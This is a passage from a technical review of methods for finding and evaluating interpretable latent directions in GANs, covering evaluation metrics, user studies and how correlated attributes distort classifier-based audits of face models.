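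On ImageNet, the learned directions were more varied than the coordinate or random ones. Of the learned directions judged interpretable, 45% changed geometry, 20% colour and 35% texture. The interpretable coordinates mostly changed colour or texture, and the random directions that changed geometry all produced a zoom. One learned direction removed the background, a change that researchers would be unlikely to train a classifier for, and Voynov and Babenko used it to produce training data for another task.

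Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Disentangled Manifolds in GANs*, extended Voynov and Babenko's method by adding a loss that keeps all steps along one direction close to their common average. They also stated that reconstructor accuracy cannot evaluate disentanglement. On anime faces, the loss reduced perceptual path length from 179 to 100, while accuracy barely moved, from 0.77 to 0.78. But path length cannot detect mixed factors either. Accuracies from different papers are also hard to compare. The unmodified method reached 0.77 on anime faces in their experiments, with a separately trained generator, but the original paper reported 0.99.

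*LatentCLR* (Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues, 2021) also learns distinguishable directions, but without a reconstructor. It edits each code in a batch along each of K directions, records how the activations at a chosen layer of the generator change, and trains the directions with a contrastive loss. The loss is lower when a direction causes similar changes in different images, and higher when those changes resemble the ones other directions cause. A direction can also depend on the code, through a matrix or a small neural network.

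One study surveyed 100 online workers about 32 BigGAN directions learned on images of one kind of bird. The paper reports that participants found about 80% of the directions meaningful, but this counts every answer other than "no". On average, participants answered "yes" for 14.4 of the 32 directions, or 45%. They saw only the original image and the two ends of each edit, so the study could not test whether a direction has the same effect across starting codes.

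The ranking of GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR varies between comparisons. Shen and Zhou preferred SeFa to GANSpace on a StyleGAN face model, and people agreed with them 59% to 41%. When Yüksel and colleagues tried to remove smiles in StyleGAN2, GANSpace cut the classifier's average smile score from 0.74 to 0.05 and LatentCLR cut it to 0.11, but SeFa cut it only to 0.50. They caution that step sizes can't be directly converted between methods, so part of such a gap may come from one method taking larger steps.

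### Whether one direction means the same thing everywhere

All the fixed directions above rely on the same vector having the same effect at every code. This is untrue by design for Generator C, which twists its code before drawing a stroke, and untrue to some degree for real generators. Härkönen and colleagues' wrinkle direction ages adult faces but has no significant effect on a child's face. In BigGAN, a component that makes images bluer could correspond to winter in one category and night in another.

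Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, had already computed directions separately at each code. The directions are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code, evaluated at that code. This is SeFa's calculation with J in place of A, so it measures amplification in the image itself. Any two of these eigenvectors also change the image in perpendicular ways, at least for very small steps.

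This method would find the two diagonals that separate tilt from width in stroke generator B, but only because tilt happens to have a larger numerical effect than width. OroJaR also depends on this difference.

To go further than a small step, Ramesh and colleagues move a little along one eigenvector, recompute J at the new code, and continue along the corresponding eigenvector there, which produces a curved path. They tried this on a GAN trained on simple shapes, with a code of three numbers. Along the first path, a square shrank, turned into a heart, grew again and then began to rotate. Only one or two properties changed at any moment, but the path as a whole did not correspond to a single property.

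On celebrity faces, following the first eigenvector from four starting codes changed the pose of one face, the gender of another, the hair length of a third and the hair colour of the fourth. Like the first coordinate of an ordinary GAN, the first eigenvector therefore doesn't control a fixed attribute, and a user would have to look at each face to know what moving along it changes. To try to fix this, GANs were trained with a penalty that aligns the eigenvectors with the coordinate axes. This brought the β-VAE score on the shapes to 92 out of 100, against 73.5 for InfoGAN, though neighbouring coordinates still shared attributes such as smiling.

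Computing a Jacobian for the whole generator is slow. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) report that Ramesh's method took hours to produce a direction for one image. Their own method, Local Basis, uses only the Jacobian of StyleGAN's mapping network and takes about 0.05 seconds. It finds the directions in which w changes most when z moves slightly. Choi and colleagues prove that these directions equal the principal components of the w codes in a small neighbourhood, so Local Basis is equivalent to applying GANSpace around one point at a time.

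The Local Basis paper argues that fixed directions damage images because a long straight step leaves the region where the mapping network puts its codes. It tests this in StyleGAN2 with 10,000 images at each of several step lengths. With GANSpace and SeFa, FID stayed fairly low for short steps but rose sharply for long ones. Local Basis had a much lower FID at long distances, both with straight steps and with a curved path that recomputes the basis as it goes.

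This test measures image quality, but an image can stay realistic while the wrong properties change. The evidence on what the directions mean consists of selected pictures. In one, GANSpace's direction for glasses also raises the head, while the matching local direction does not. Jahanian and colleagues found that curved zooms looked less realistic than straight ones. This is compatible with Choi's result because Choi's curves follow the region of ordinary latent codes, while Jahanian's follow whatever path best imitates the requested edit.

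Choi and colleagues also measured how much the local directions change from one code to another, using the angles between the subspaces that the top few directions span at each code. Subspaces at neighbouring codes were close together. Those at two random codes were much further apart, but still closer than two random subspaces. The GANSpace subspace was closer to the local subspaces than those at two random codes were to each other, but not as close as those at neighbouring codes.

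This suggests that a single global direction captures some, but not all, of what is common to the whole space, which explains why GANSpace often works. However, the measurement concerns only where the codes lie. It cannot establish whether the direction for "older" is the same at two codes, because the mapping network's geometry does not show how the later layers use w.

Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, learned curved paths with Voynov and Babenko's loss. Each path has its own function over the latent space, a sum of smooth bumps:

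$$f_k(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\big(-\gamma_i \|z - s_i\|^2\big)$$

Here s_i is the centre of a bump, α_i its height and γ_i its narrowness. From any code, the path goes in the direction in which f_k rises fastest, so a step of size ε is ε∇f_k/‖∇f_k‖. The bumps come in pairs with opposite heights and equal widths. If every γ_i is very small, the bumps are so broad that the slope is almost the same everywhere, and the path becomes a straight line. Voynov and Babenko's method is therefore a special case, and training could have found it if straight paths were the easiest to tell apart.

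On four generators, the curved paths were easier to tell apart than the straight ones. Tzelepis and colleagues object to judging directions by eye or by laborious human labelling, so they use attribute classifiers to track how scores change along each path. They report that curved paths change the attributes more over the same distance, mix them less, and can be followed further before the images deteriorate.

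Tzelepis and colleagues make a weaker argument in their supplement. Adding more bumps per path made the reconstructor more accurate, and they infer that this makes the paths more likely to be interpretable. Voynov and Babenko's ratings of anime faces are a counterexample to that inference, and a more flexible path should be easier to distinguish in any case.

### Naming directions after the search

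The directions these searches find have no labels. GANSpace includes an interface in which a user moves a slider, chooses a range of layers, looks at the images and types in a label. Härkönen and colleagues describe this as an optional one-time effort, and it takes far less work than labelling thousands of images. It also lets the user try a very large number of combinations of direction and layer range in search of a change they can name.

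A StyleGAN2 model with 512 components and 18 layers has 171 continuous ranges of layers, so pairing each component with each range gives 87,552 possible edits. Even if all of these edits were meaningless, and only one in a thousand looked clean on the few faces a user tried, there would be about 88 to put in a figure. Some selection is legitimate, because a user needs only one working control for each property. But pictures of chosen edits cannot show how often the method succeeds or whether those edits work on other faces.

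In the CelebA-HQ ratings, assessors judged 29% of random directions interpretable. Voynov and Babenko learned 200 directions for that generator, and a random set of the same size would contain about 58 interpretable ones, enough to fill several pages of a paper with attractive face edits. Showing that a method does better than a user searching through random directions therefore requires rating every direction it finds alongside random ones.

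Selection also affects comparisons between methods. To compare GANSpace with supervised directions for smiling or glasses, Härkönen and colleagues looked for matching edits by hand in their own interface. They reported close matches with slightly more entanglement. The supervised method had to produce a direction for a property named beforehand, whereas they could choose the best match from everything GANSpace had found. Yüksel and colleagues scored only attributes that all three methods had found and for which they had a classifier. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they picked their additional examples by manual inspection. Tzelepis and colleagues choose paths with a classifier, which is more systematic but is still selection if the same images are used to choose a path and to score it.

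A direction's name can also imply too much. Härkönen and colleagues labelled one direction "baldness" and found that its effect depended on the starting face. Yüksel and colleagues found three different directions that all made people smile, so the label "smile" does not identify a single direction. A viewer who names a direction after looking at a row of images can also pick the most obvious change and miss a smaller one, such as the microphone at one end of the gender control.

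Voynov and Babenko proposed an automatic check of latent directions that doesn't require anyone to name them. A classifier learns to distinguish images generated by moving forwards along a direction from those generated by moving backwards, then sorts real photographs into the same two groups. A second classifier is trained only on the sorted photographs and tested on the generated images. If it succeeds, the direction probably corresponds to some difference that exists in real data. A direction that changes both age and glasses could still pass, because the two often appear together in real photographs.

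Another solution is to choose what each path should mean before the search. *ContraCLIP* (2022) uses the same kind of curved paths as WarpedGANSpace, but trains each one to follow the difference between two contrasting sentences. This gives up the main attraction of an unsupervised search, which is finding controls nobody thought to ask for.

Recent work still uses these methods but is more cautious about the directions they find. De Mitri and colleagues' survey of GANs for limited data covers GANSpace as a way to control synthetic data and to make it more varied, and the second use doesn't require naming the directions. *DiffEx* (2025), which looks for differences between microscope images of cells, applies the contrastive search to a diffusion-based model. It then ranks the directions by how much they change a classifier's output, so the choice no longer depends on which edits look striking.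 *LatentGandr* (2026), like *SCALEX*, treats diffusion models as harder to interpret in this way than GANs.

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) studies what AI models that process images and text expect the world to look like. It infers this from slider positions, so each slider needs a clear meaning. Earlier experiments of this type, with human participants, used StyleGAN and GANSpace. The 2026 paper describes GANSpace's directions as only sometimes recognisable and often entangled, so it uses SliderSpace, which divides a diffusion model's visual range into named axes.

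## Judging a control on real images

A direction or style channel can have a convincing name and still be a poor control. A genuine control has to meet five criteria, and researchers have found controls that fail each of them:

| Criterion | A control that fails it |
|---|---|
| It changes the target property | BigGAN's colour direction turns sports cars blue but leaves fire engines red |
| It leaves other properties alone | GANSpace's lipstick direction also changes how light the face is |
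| It works from any starting code | A "youth" direction in StyleGAN makes three faces younger, but also changes the smile of one and removes the glasses of another |
| It keeps the image realistic | An edit that works on generated faces leaves artifacts in a photograph converted to an S code |
| It keeps the same person | InterFaceGAN's lipstick direction can turn the face into someone else's |

Jahanian and colleagues reported the fire engines. *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) showed the youth direction, and Wu and colleagues showed the other three.

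### Re-scoring

Re-scoring tests whether an edit changes its target and leaves other properties alone. The comparison of SeFa with InterFaceGAN on ProGAN relied on this test, which scores 2,000 generated faces with attribute classifiers before and after an edit. Shen and colleagues also ran it on StyleGAN's Z and W. The average changes for the three attributes that tend to occur together were:

| Edit towards | Generator and space | Age score | Gender score | Glasses score |
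|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | ProGAN | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Older | StyleGAN, Z | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Older | StyleGAN, W | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Male | ProGAN | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Male | StyleGAN, Z | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Male | StyleGAN, W | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Glasses | ProGAN | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Glasses | StyleGAN, Z | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Glasses | StyleGAN, W | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

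Edits to pose and smile raised their own scores by 0.47 to 0.60 in all three spaces.

A good control has a high value in its own column and values near zero in the others. In StyleGAN's Z, adding glasses raises the age score almost as much as the glasses score. Side effects are much smaller in W, where five of the six are below 0.1. The sixth comes from ageing a face, which raises the glasses score by 0.20.

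Shen and colleagues note that side effects can be asymmetric, which the cosine between two normals cannot show. On ProGAN, ageing a face adds 0.08 to the glasses score, while adding glasses adds 0.19 to the age score. Most of this difference comes from the scales of the two scores, since ageing adds 0.50 to the age score and adding glasses adds 0.24 to the glasses score. Under InterFaceGAN's linear model, with steps of equal length, a side effect equals the affected score's own change multiplied by the cosine between the normals, which is 0.38 here. Ageing should therefore add 0.38 × 0.24 ≈ 0.09 to the glasses score, and adding glasses should add 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19 to the age score. In W the asymmetry is reversed, with ageing adding 0.20 to the glasses score and glasses adding 0.09 to the age score, which the linear model cannot explain.

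Users can also find which of StyleGAN's layers an edit depends on by changing w for only some layers and re-scoring the images. Moving w along the pose direction in all layers raised the pose score by 0.51, compared with 0.42 for only the first two layers and 0.03 for only the fifth and sixth. The smile edit depended mainly on the third to sixth layers.

The main weakness of re-scoring is that it reports averages. An edit that removes the glasses from one face in ten and leaves the rest alone lowers the average glasses score about as much as an edit that lowers every score slightly. The numbers also grow with step length, so they cannot rank two methods that take steps of different sizes.

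### Attribute dependency

Wu and colleagues dealt with step size by fixing how much the target changes. For each image they search for the edit strength that moves the target's score by a set amount, then measure how far the other scores move. They call the result attribute dependency (AD). If A is the set of attributes, t is the target and k is the number of other attributes, then

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in A \setminus t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\Big], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \in A \setminus t} \frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\Big]$$

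Here l_i is the classifier's raw output for attribute i, before conversion to a probability, Δl_i is its change during the edit, σ(l_i) is its standard deviation over 500,000 generated images, and 𝔼 is the average over the edited images. The published formula has no absolute value signs, but without them a rise in one attribute could cancel a fall in another. Raw outputs work better than probabilities because a classifier gives light and heavy lipstick almost the same probability but different raw outputs.

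Suppose the attributes are grey hair, glasses and smiling, and the target is grey hair. Their raw outputs have standard deviations of 4, 5 and 2 respectively. The search raises the edit strength until the grey-hair output has moved by 4, which is one standard deviation. If the glasses output has then moved by 1 and the smile output by 1.2, they have changed by 1/5 = 0.2 and 1.2/2 = 0.6 standard deviations, so mean-AD is 0.4 and max-AD is 0.6. A second method that moves both by 0.4 standard deviations has the same mean-AD but a lower max-AD.

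The choice between mean and max matters more with many attributes. Wu and colleagues used 31, which leaves 30 besides the target. An edit that shifts one of those 30 by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged has a max-AD of 1.5 but a mean-AD of only 0.05, though a viewer would notice the side effect at once.

They compared their single style channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on gender, grey hair and lipstick, the attributes for which all three methods had a control. They edited images that showed little or none of the target attribute, moving its score by a quarter, a half, three quarters or one standard deviation. They also regenerated each image from the same code with fresh noise, to see how much the classifiers' outputs vary when nothing meaningful has changed.

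The style channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every strength, and a lower max-AD. In example images at a deliberately strong setting, GANSpace aged the rest of the face when it made hair grey, and InterFaceGAN added wrinkles. The style channel for gender kept the hairstyle and changed the face very little.

The comparison favours the style channels in one respect, because the classifiers that measured AD had also picked the example faces that Wu and colleagues used to find the channels. The test also covers only 3,000 images on which the search succeeded for every method. This leaves out the starting codes from which a control fails to reach its target, so a control that works on half of all faces could get an excellent AD.

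### Following a direction from many codes

Jeong and colleagues built an interactive tool to find inconsistent controls, which averages and exclusions both hide. Given a direction a and a set of StyleGAN codes, the tool removes the component along a from each code z, giving z − (a·z)a, so that every walk is centred on the same neutral position. It then generates a row of images at equal steps along a and scores each image with attribute classifiers.

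For every attribute and every walk, the tool fits a straight line to the scores and records its slope and R², the share of the variation the line explains. If the glasses scores in four successive images are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the slope is −0.32 per step and R² is 0.8. A user can see whether the slopes agree across walks. With the youth direction, the age slopes would agree, while the glasses slopes would be steep for some faces and flat for others.

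The tool also groups walks by how the generator's internal activations change, so the groups do not depend on which classifiers are available. Jeong and colleagues used it and found that supervised and unsupervised directions that seem to control the same property can have very different other effects.

A straight-line fit can miss a score that rises and then falls back, because the fitted slope can be zero. The tool also doesn't produce an overall rating, so a person has to inspect the plots for each direction. This makes it better suited to diagnosing one control than to ranking hundreds.

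### Identity and realism

For faces, researchers test identity with a face-recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. Shen and colleagues measured the cosine distance between these lists before and after an edit, where 0 means no change:

| Edit | ProGAN | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
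| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Glasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

W preserves identity best for every edit. Its glasses edit changed the face less than ProGAN's (0.37 against 0.55) and also raised the glasses score more. In a similar test with the recognition network FaceNet, Wu and colleagues found that edits to their style channels changed identity less than GANSpace or InterFaceGAN edits did.

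These distances have no obvious threshold for a successful edit. Glasses and a turned head make faces harder to recognise, so even a perfect glasses edit would probably score above zero. It is unclear what a perfect gender edit should preserve. The measure is most useful for comparing two methods that make the same edit at the same strength.

FID, the usual test of realism, is poorly suited to edited images because it compares whole sets of images and cannot identify the occasional face that an edit has ruined. Borji (2021) notes in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that FID usually needs more than 50,000 images and that smaller samples tend to inflate the score.

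FID can also worsen when an edit works. If a direction ages every face perfectly, the edited set contains far more old people than the training photographs do, and FID rises, whereas a direction that does nothing leaves FID unchanged. *ObjectMorpher* (2026), which presents a tool for moving and reshaping objects in photographs, raises the same problem with automatic measures and relies mainly on ratings from 20 people.

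### Editing a photograph: GAN inversion

All the measurements above come from generated images, whose latent codes the researchers already had. This includes attribute dependency, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a metric for real images. A photograph doesn't come with a code, so before applying a control, a user has to find a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph. This step is called GAN inversion.

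One way to invert a photograph is to hold the generator fixed and adjust the code by gradient descent, often over thousands of steps, until the output matches the photograph. The other is to train an encoder that predicts the code directly. Both work only if the generator can produce the image. When Shen and colleagues inverted faces in ProGAN, both approaches did poorly, and the generator tended to turn East Asian faces into Western ones. Such an inversion loses the person's identity before any edit begins. StyleGAN did much better when the optimisation could choose a separate w for each layer.

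Wu and colleagues optimised codes for the same photographs in W, W+ and S, and found that accuracy and editability pull in opposite directions:

| Space | Accuracy of the reconstruction | Naturalness after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| W | lowest | highest |
| W+ | middle | middle |
| S | highest | lowest |

S has slightly fewer dimensions than W+ but is more flexible, because some pairs of layers that share one w in W+ have separate styles in S. The optimiser can therefore match a photograph with combinations of style values that the generator never used in training. The match can be very close, but the generator was not trained on the codes around it, so a control that works on generated faces produces artifacts there.

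As a compromise, the team trained an encoder to predict S codes and then ran only 50 optimisation steps from its prediction. They say the encoder places a photograph close to ordinary codes and the short optimisation only refines the result. The edited photographs look free of artifacts, but the evidence is a selection of pictures.

Because of this trade-off, an inversion method needs separate tests of reconstruction and editing. *HyperInverter* (2022), which proposes an inversion method for StyleGAN, asked 35 people to rank reconstructions of 30 church photographs and 26 people to rank edits of the same photographs. The second group ranked the edits by how well they preserved details other than the edited attribute. They did not have to judge whether the edit had happened, so a method that left the photograph unchanged would have ranked very high.

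Shen and colleagues also tried avoiding inversion. They used InterFaceGAN to generate 10,000 pairs of faces, before and after an edit, and trained an image-to-image network to make the same edit. This network works directly on photographs and preserved identity better than an encoder did. It worked well for glasses and gender but less well for smiles, which require the lips to move, and it is unsuitable for turning a head. It presumably also learns any side effect that the original direction produced in the training pairs.

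### Rebuilding a target with sliders

A classifier can check only the properties it was trained to detect, and a good score does not guarantee that a person can use the control. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested usability directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Their program draws two random codes and generates a picture from each. The participant has to turn the first picture into the second by adjusting the first code, with a slider for each continuous coordinate and buttons for each categorical one.

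The program shows how closely the pictures match and accepts the answer at a 90% match for simple shapes and curves, or 75% for handwritten digits. Participants can skip a question after trying for 30 seconds (45 for digits). Every question starts from new codes, so a slider whose effect changes from code to code helps little.

The team used three datasets. Two of them, dSprites and Sinelines, have known factors. Sinelines consists of curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. On these two datasets, the team compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE, and a generator whose sliders are the true factors. On the third dataset, handwritten digits, which have no known factors, they added InfoGAN, a β-TCVAE (a VAE with a penalty on dependence between coordinates), and a version of the β-TCVAE that used labels to learn a separate selector for the digit.

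The participants were online workers. Ninety took part in the experiments with known factors, 30 of whom did the reconstruction task, and 105 worked with digits, 15 for each model. Another 13 people did the tasks while describing their reasoning aloud. These are the results for models with five coordinates:

| Dataset | Model | DCI disentanglement | Questions solved | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
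| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
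| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors was highly significant on both synthetic datasets. In a more conventional test, participants saw one picture and guessed whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, with the help of latent traversals or groups of example pictures. No difference between the models in this test remained significant after correction for the number of statistical tests. On Sinelines, people who used the example pictures did better with the entangled autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%).

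Participants in the conventional test could match pictures by eye without understanding what a coordinate did. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike within each group that matching was trivial. The true factors included rotation and phase, whose lowest and highest values look the same. People shown traversals could not reliably tell an entangled model from a perfectly disentangled one, which is a concern because GAN papers usually offer traversals as evidence of disentanglement.

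Participants also found the dSprites VAE much harder to use than the Sinelines VAE, although both have a DCI disentanglement of 0.40. Two of the dSprites sliders moved the shape diagonally, mixing horizontal and vertical position as stroke generator B mixes tilt with width. The Sinelines VAE had separate sliders for the line's slope and height.

InfoGAN is the only GAN in the study, and its result is inconclusive. With 15 people per model and a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, its 13-point lead over the autoencoder could easily be due to chance. Some participants also never noticed that they could use the category buttons, which would have lowered the results for InfoGAN and the labelled model. Ross and colleagues excluded people who solved none of the seven digit questions. In the versions with ten coordinates instead of five, this left 42% of the autoencoder's participants and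 88% of the labelled model's, so the real gap between those two is probably larger than the published one.

When the ten people who described their reasoning on digits understood a model's sliders, they knew which one to move and in which direction. With other models, they moved sliders one after another and watched the agreement figure. One participant said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. Eight of the ten complained that the agreement figure did not match their own sense of similarity.

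Rebuilding a target image with sliders becomes overwhelming when there are hundreds of them, so this task cannot test all 512 coordinates of StyleGAN's W space at once. *LatentGandr* applies the task to StyleGAN2 with eight sliders. Fifteen students each rebuilt six pictures of wild animals with two interfaces. One had sliders for the eight leading principal components of the whole latent space, as in GANSpace. In the other, users first chose a neighbourhood of similar images and then moved along components computed from the codes in that neighbourhood.

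Users got about equally close to the targets with both interfaces, but they needed more actions and more time with the local one. This small study does not support the idea that local directions make better controls for people, although participants found it easier to choose a starting point with the local interface. Distance in StyleGAN2's style space was also an imperfect measure, because some images further from the target looked more like it than closer ones did. Participants said sliders became harder to interpret when one changed several features or when two had overlapping effects.

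### Asking people to rate finished edits

Since 2024, most user studies have had participants judge finished edits made with diffusion models or other successors to GANs. These studies work best when participants rate each criterion separately. In *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (2025), 42 people rated how much the target had changed, how similar the rest of the image was to the source, and how realistic the result looked. In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), participants gave one rating for whether the intended change had happened and another for disentanglement.

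People can rank editing systems differently when asked separately about preserving the original image and following the instruction. In *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026), 30 people compared edits by four systems. They preferred Qwen-Image to VAREdit for preserving the original (30% against 23%), but VAREdit to Qwen-Image for following the instruction (27% against 23%). A single question about which edit was better would not have shown this difference.

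*SAEdit* (2025) showed each edit at three strengths and asked which method better preserved identity. This is a harder test than showing a single image per edit, because a control that preserves identity at low strength may not preserve it at high strength.

Automatic measures can replace some of this work. *Training-free Geometric Image Editing on Diffusion Models* (2025) compared seven of them with the votes of 35 people and found that they mostly agreed with the votes, except for the measure of whether the edit did what the user asked.

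Borji warns that human ratings are subjective and hard to replicate, because interface design, pay and the time allowed differ between studies. Judges also need to know what realistic images in the field look like, so a study of generated chest X-rays needs doctors.

### Which measure covers which criterion

| Measure | Changes the target | Leaves other properties alone | Works from any code | Realistic | Same person |
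|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | yes | listed attributes, on average | no | no | no |
| Attribute dependency | fixed in advance | listed attributes | no | no | no |
| Score trends along many walks | yes | listed attributes | yes | no | no |
| Face-recognition distance | no | no | no | no | partly |
| FID of edited images | no | no | no | only as a set | no |
| Interactive reconstruction | indirectly | indirectly | yes | no | no |
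| Ratings of finished edits | if asked | if asked | no | if asked | if asked |

Perceptual path length and linear separability score a whole latent space, so they cover none of the five criteria, and neither does reconstructor accuracy.

No measure in the table tests whether a control works from every starting point on real photographs. The two that test consistency use generated images, and the studies that use photographs rate a few dozen edits one at a time.

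No measure counts how often an edit meets all five criteria at once. If a control met each criterion on 80% of photographs, and the failures were independent, it would meet all five on only 33%. A researcher could invert several hundred photographs, apply the same edit to each, and report the share that meet all five criteria.

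## Correlated attributes and tests by use

Most tests of a control depend on attribute classifiers trained on photographs, often the same photographs used to train the generator. If older people in the photographs wear glasses more often than younger people, a generator's "age" direction may add glasses, and an age classifier may treat glasses as a sign of age. The added glasses could then raise the edit's age score, even though they are a side effect.

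### How a shared correlation hides a side effect

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 faces:

| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Younger | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Take a deliberately crude age classifier that calls every face with glasses older. It is right about 300 + 400 = 700 of the photographs. Now apply three different edits to the 400 younger faces without glasses:

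| Edit | Faces that really look older | Faces with glasses | Faces the classifier calls older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages the face only | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds glasses only | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Ages the face and adds glasses | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The clean edit, which ages the face without adding glasses, scores zero, while the edit that adds glasses without ageing the face gets the maximum score. A real classifier would also use wrinkles and hair colour, so it would make smaller errors in the same direction. Relying on glasses is penalised only on the 300 photographs that break the pattern (older people without glasses and younger people with them), and a stronger correlation leaves fewer of these. A glasses classifier that relies partly on wrinkles can make the opposite mistake and report glasses after a clean age edit.

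Real classifiers show similar errors. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton and colleagues trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs. It wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup, compared with 12.3% of those without. It also missed fewer real smiles on faces with heavy makeup (4.1%, compared with 9.8%). This pattern is consistent with the classifier using makeup as evidence of a smile.

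### Truer, or less faithful to the data?

Removing the correlation from the generator, so that age and glasses vary independently, would make it misrepresent the data. With 500 older faces and 400 pairs of glasses distributed independently, only 200 older faces would have glasses instead of 300, and a discriminator could learn to detect the shortage. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the equivalent result for models that maximise the probability of the data. If the true factors are correlated, a disentangled model with independent coordinates cannot reach the best score, so training favours an entangled one.

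In the toy data, 40% of all faces have glasses, but 60% of the older ones do, so an accurate code for age must carry information about glasses. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) concludes that independent codes are impossible in this situation, even with full labels. It proposes a weaker requirement, conditional independence. Among older faces, for example, the age part of the code should give no further information about the glasses part.

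With separate controls, a user can still reproduce a correlation between attributes by choosing some combinations of settings more often than others, provided that the generator doesn't force the settings to be independent. For example, a user with separate controls for age and glasses can match the table exactly by choosing "older with glasses" 300 times in 1,000 and each other combination as often as it appears there. If the age control always added glasses, the user couldn't produce the 200 older faces without them.

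Some evidence suggests that a method can learn separate factors from correlated data. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) presents a method that requires only that mixtures of factors form valid images. When one to three pairs of factors in a synthetic dataset were correlated, the method's DCI score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80, a smaller change than the 0.105 spread across its three training runs without correlation. However, synthetic scenes are an easy case because their factors are known to be separable.

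A third view is that the right behaviour depends on what causes what, and on whether the user selects for an attribute or intervenes on it. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu et al., 2017) builds this into a generator, using a graph in which gender influences whether a person has a mustache. If a user asks for faces with mustaches, the model produces only men, as in the data. If the user instead intervenes to give everyone a mustache, the share of men stays at 42%, and the model draws women with mustaches, which it never saw in training.

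Eyesight tends to worsen with age, so a control that makes a person thirty years older should add glasses to some faces, but a control for glasses should never add wrinkles. Someone has to supply that causal order. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, points out that CausalGAN assumes the complete causal graph among the labels is known. An ordinary latent space has no such graph, and Denton and colleagues warn against inferring one from it. If a direction changes both age and hair colour, it would be wrong to conclude from this that either one causes the other.

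A generator meant to imitate a population should reproduce the correlations between attributes in that population. But a researcher testing whether age alone affects another system needs to change age in the generated samples without changing other attributes.

### Auditing classifiers with edited faces

Denton and colleagues wanted a control of that kind to test their smile classifier, which was right about 89.3% of the CelebA photographs. They trained a ProGAN on CelebA, along with an encoder that estimates a photograph's code. For each attribute they fitted a direction d much as InterFaceGAN does, from 800 codes of faces that had it and 800 of faces that lacked it. They then measured the average change in the classifier's score f:

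$$S(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\big]$$

Makeup should not affect whether a face is smiling, so a large value for the makeup direction suggests a bias. However, opposite changes can cancel out in the average. If an edit switches 8 faces in 100 from "not smiling" to "smiling" and 3 the other way, the same formula applied to yes-or-no predictions gives 0.05, although 11 predictions changed. Denton and colleagues therefore counted the two kinds of switch separately.

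The classifier's scores changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and changed more for faces it was unsure about. Edits along the directions for youth, blond hair, stubble and heavy makeup changed its predictions for some faces whose mouths looked the same before and after.

The edits sometimes changed other attributes, even though the faces used to fit each direction were balanced for smiling and gender. The makeup direction sometimes changed hair length or colour and added or removed a beard, so if a prediction switched after a makeup edit, the beard might be the cause. Denton and colleagues proposed asking people what else each edit changed, but they relied on their own inspection and left the larger study for later.

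They also declined to edit CelebA's "Male" attribute. Its labels treat gender as binary and visible, and a direction fitted to them would change many of the features that people commonly read as signs of gender together. Removing the attribute's correlations with those features might leave nothing to control.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) edited perceived gender and had people check every image. They were responding to an earlier audit of commercial gender classifiers, which found the most errors on dark-skinned women. That audit used portraits of members of parliament, in which hair length is correlated with skin tone. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, for example, so the portraits could not show whether skin tone or hair length caused the errors.

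Their procedure had four steps:

1. Generate 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and have people rate their gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smile and realism. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided attribute classifiers because a classifier's own correlations would leak into the directions.
2. Fit a latent direction to each attribute and project out the other attributes.
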